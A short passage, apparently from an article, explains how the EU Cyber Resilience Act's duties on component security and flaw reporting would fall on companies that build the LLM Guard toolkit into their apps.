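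The Act could affect guard models more through the companies that use them. A manufacturer that sells an app in the EU must check the security of the components it builds in, including free ones, and deal with their flaws for a support period, normally at least five years. If the manufacturer finds a flaw in a component, it must tell the component's maintainer and share any fix it has written. A company that built LLM Guard into such an app would have no maintainer at Protect AI to tell, and would have to repair the toolkit itself or replace it.
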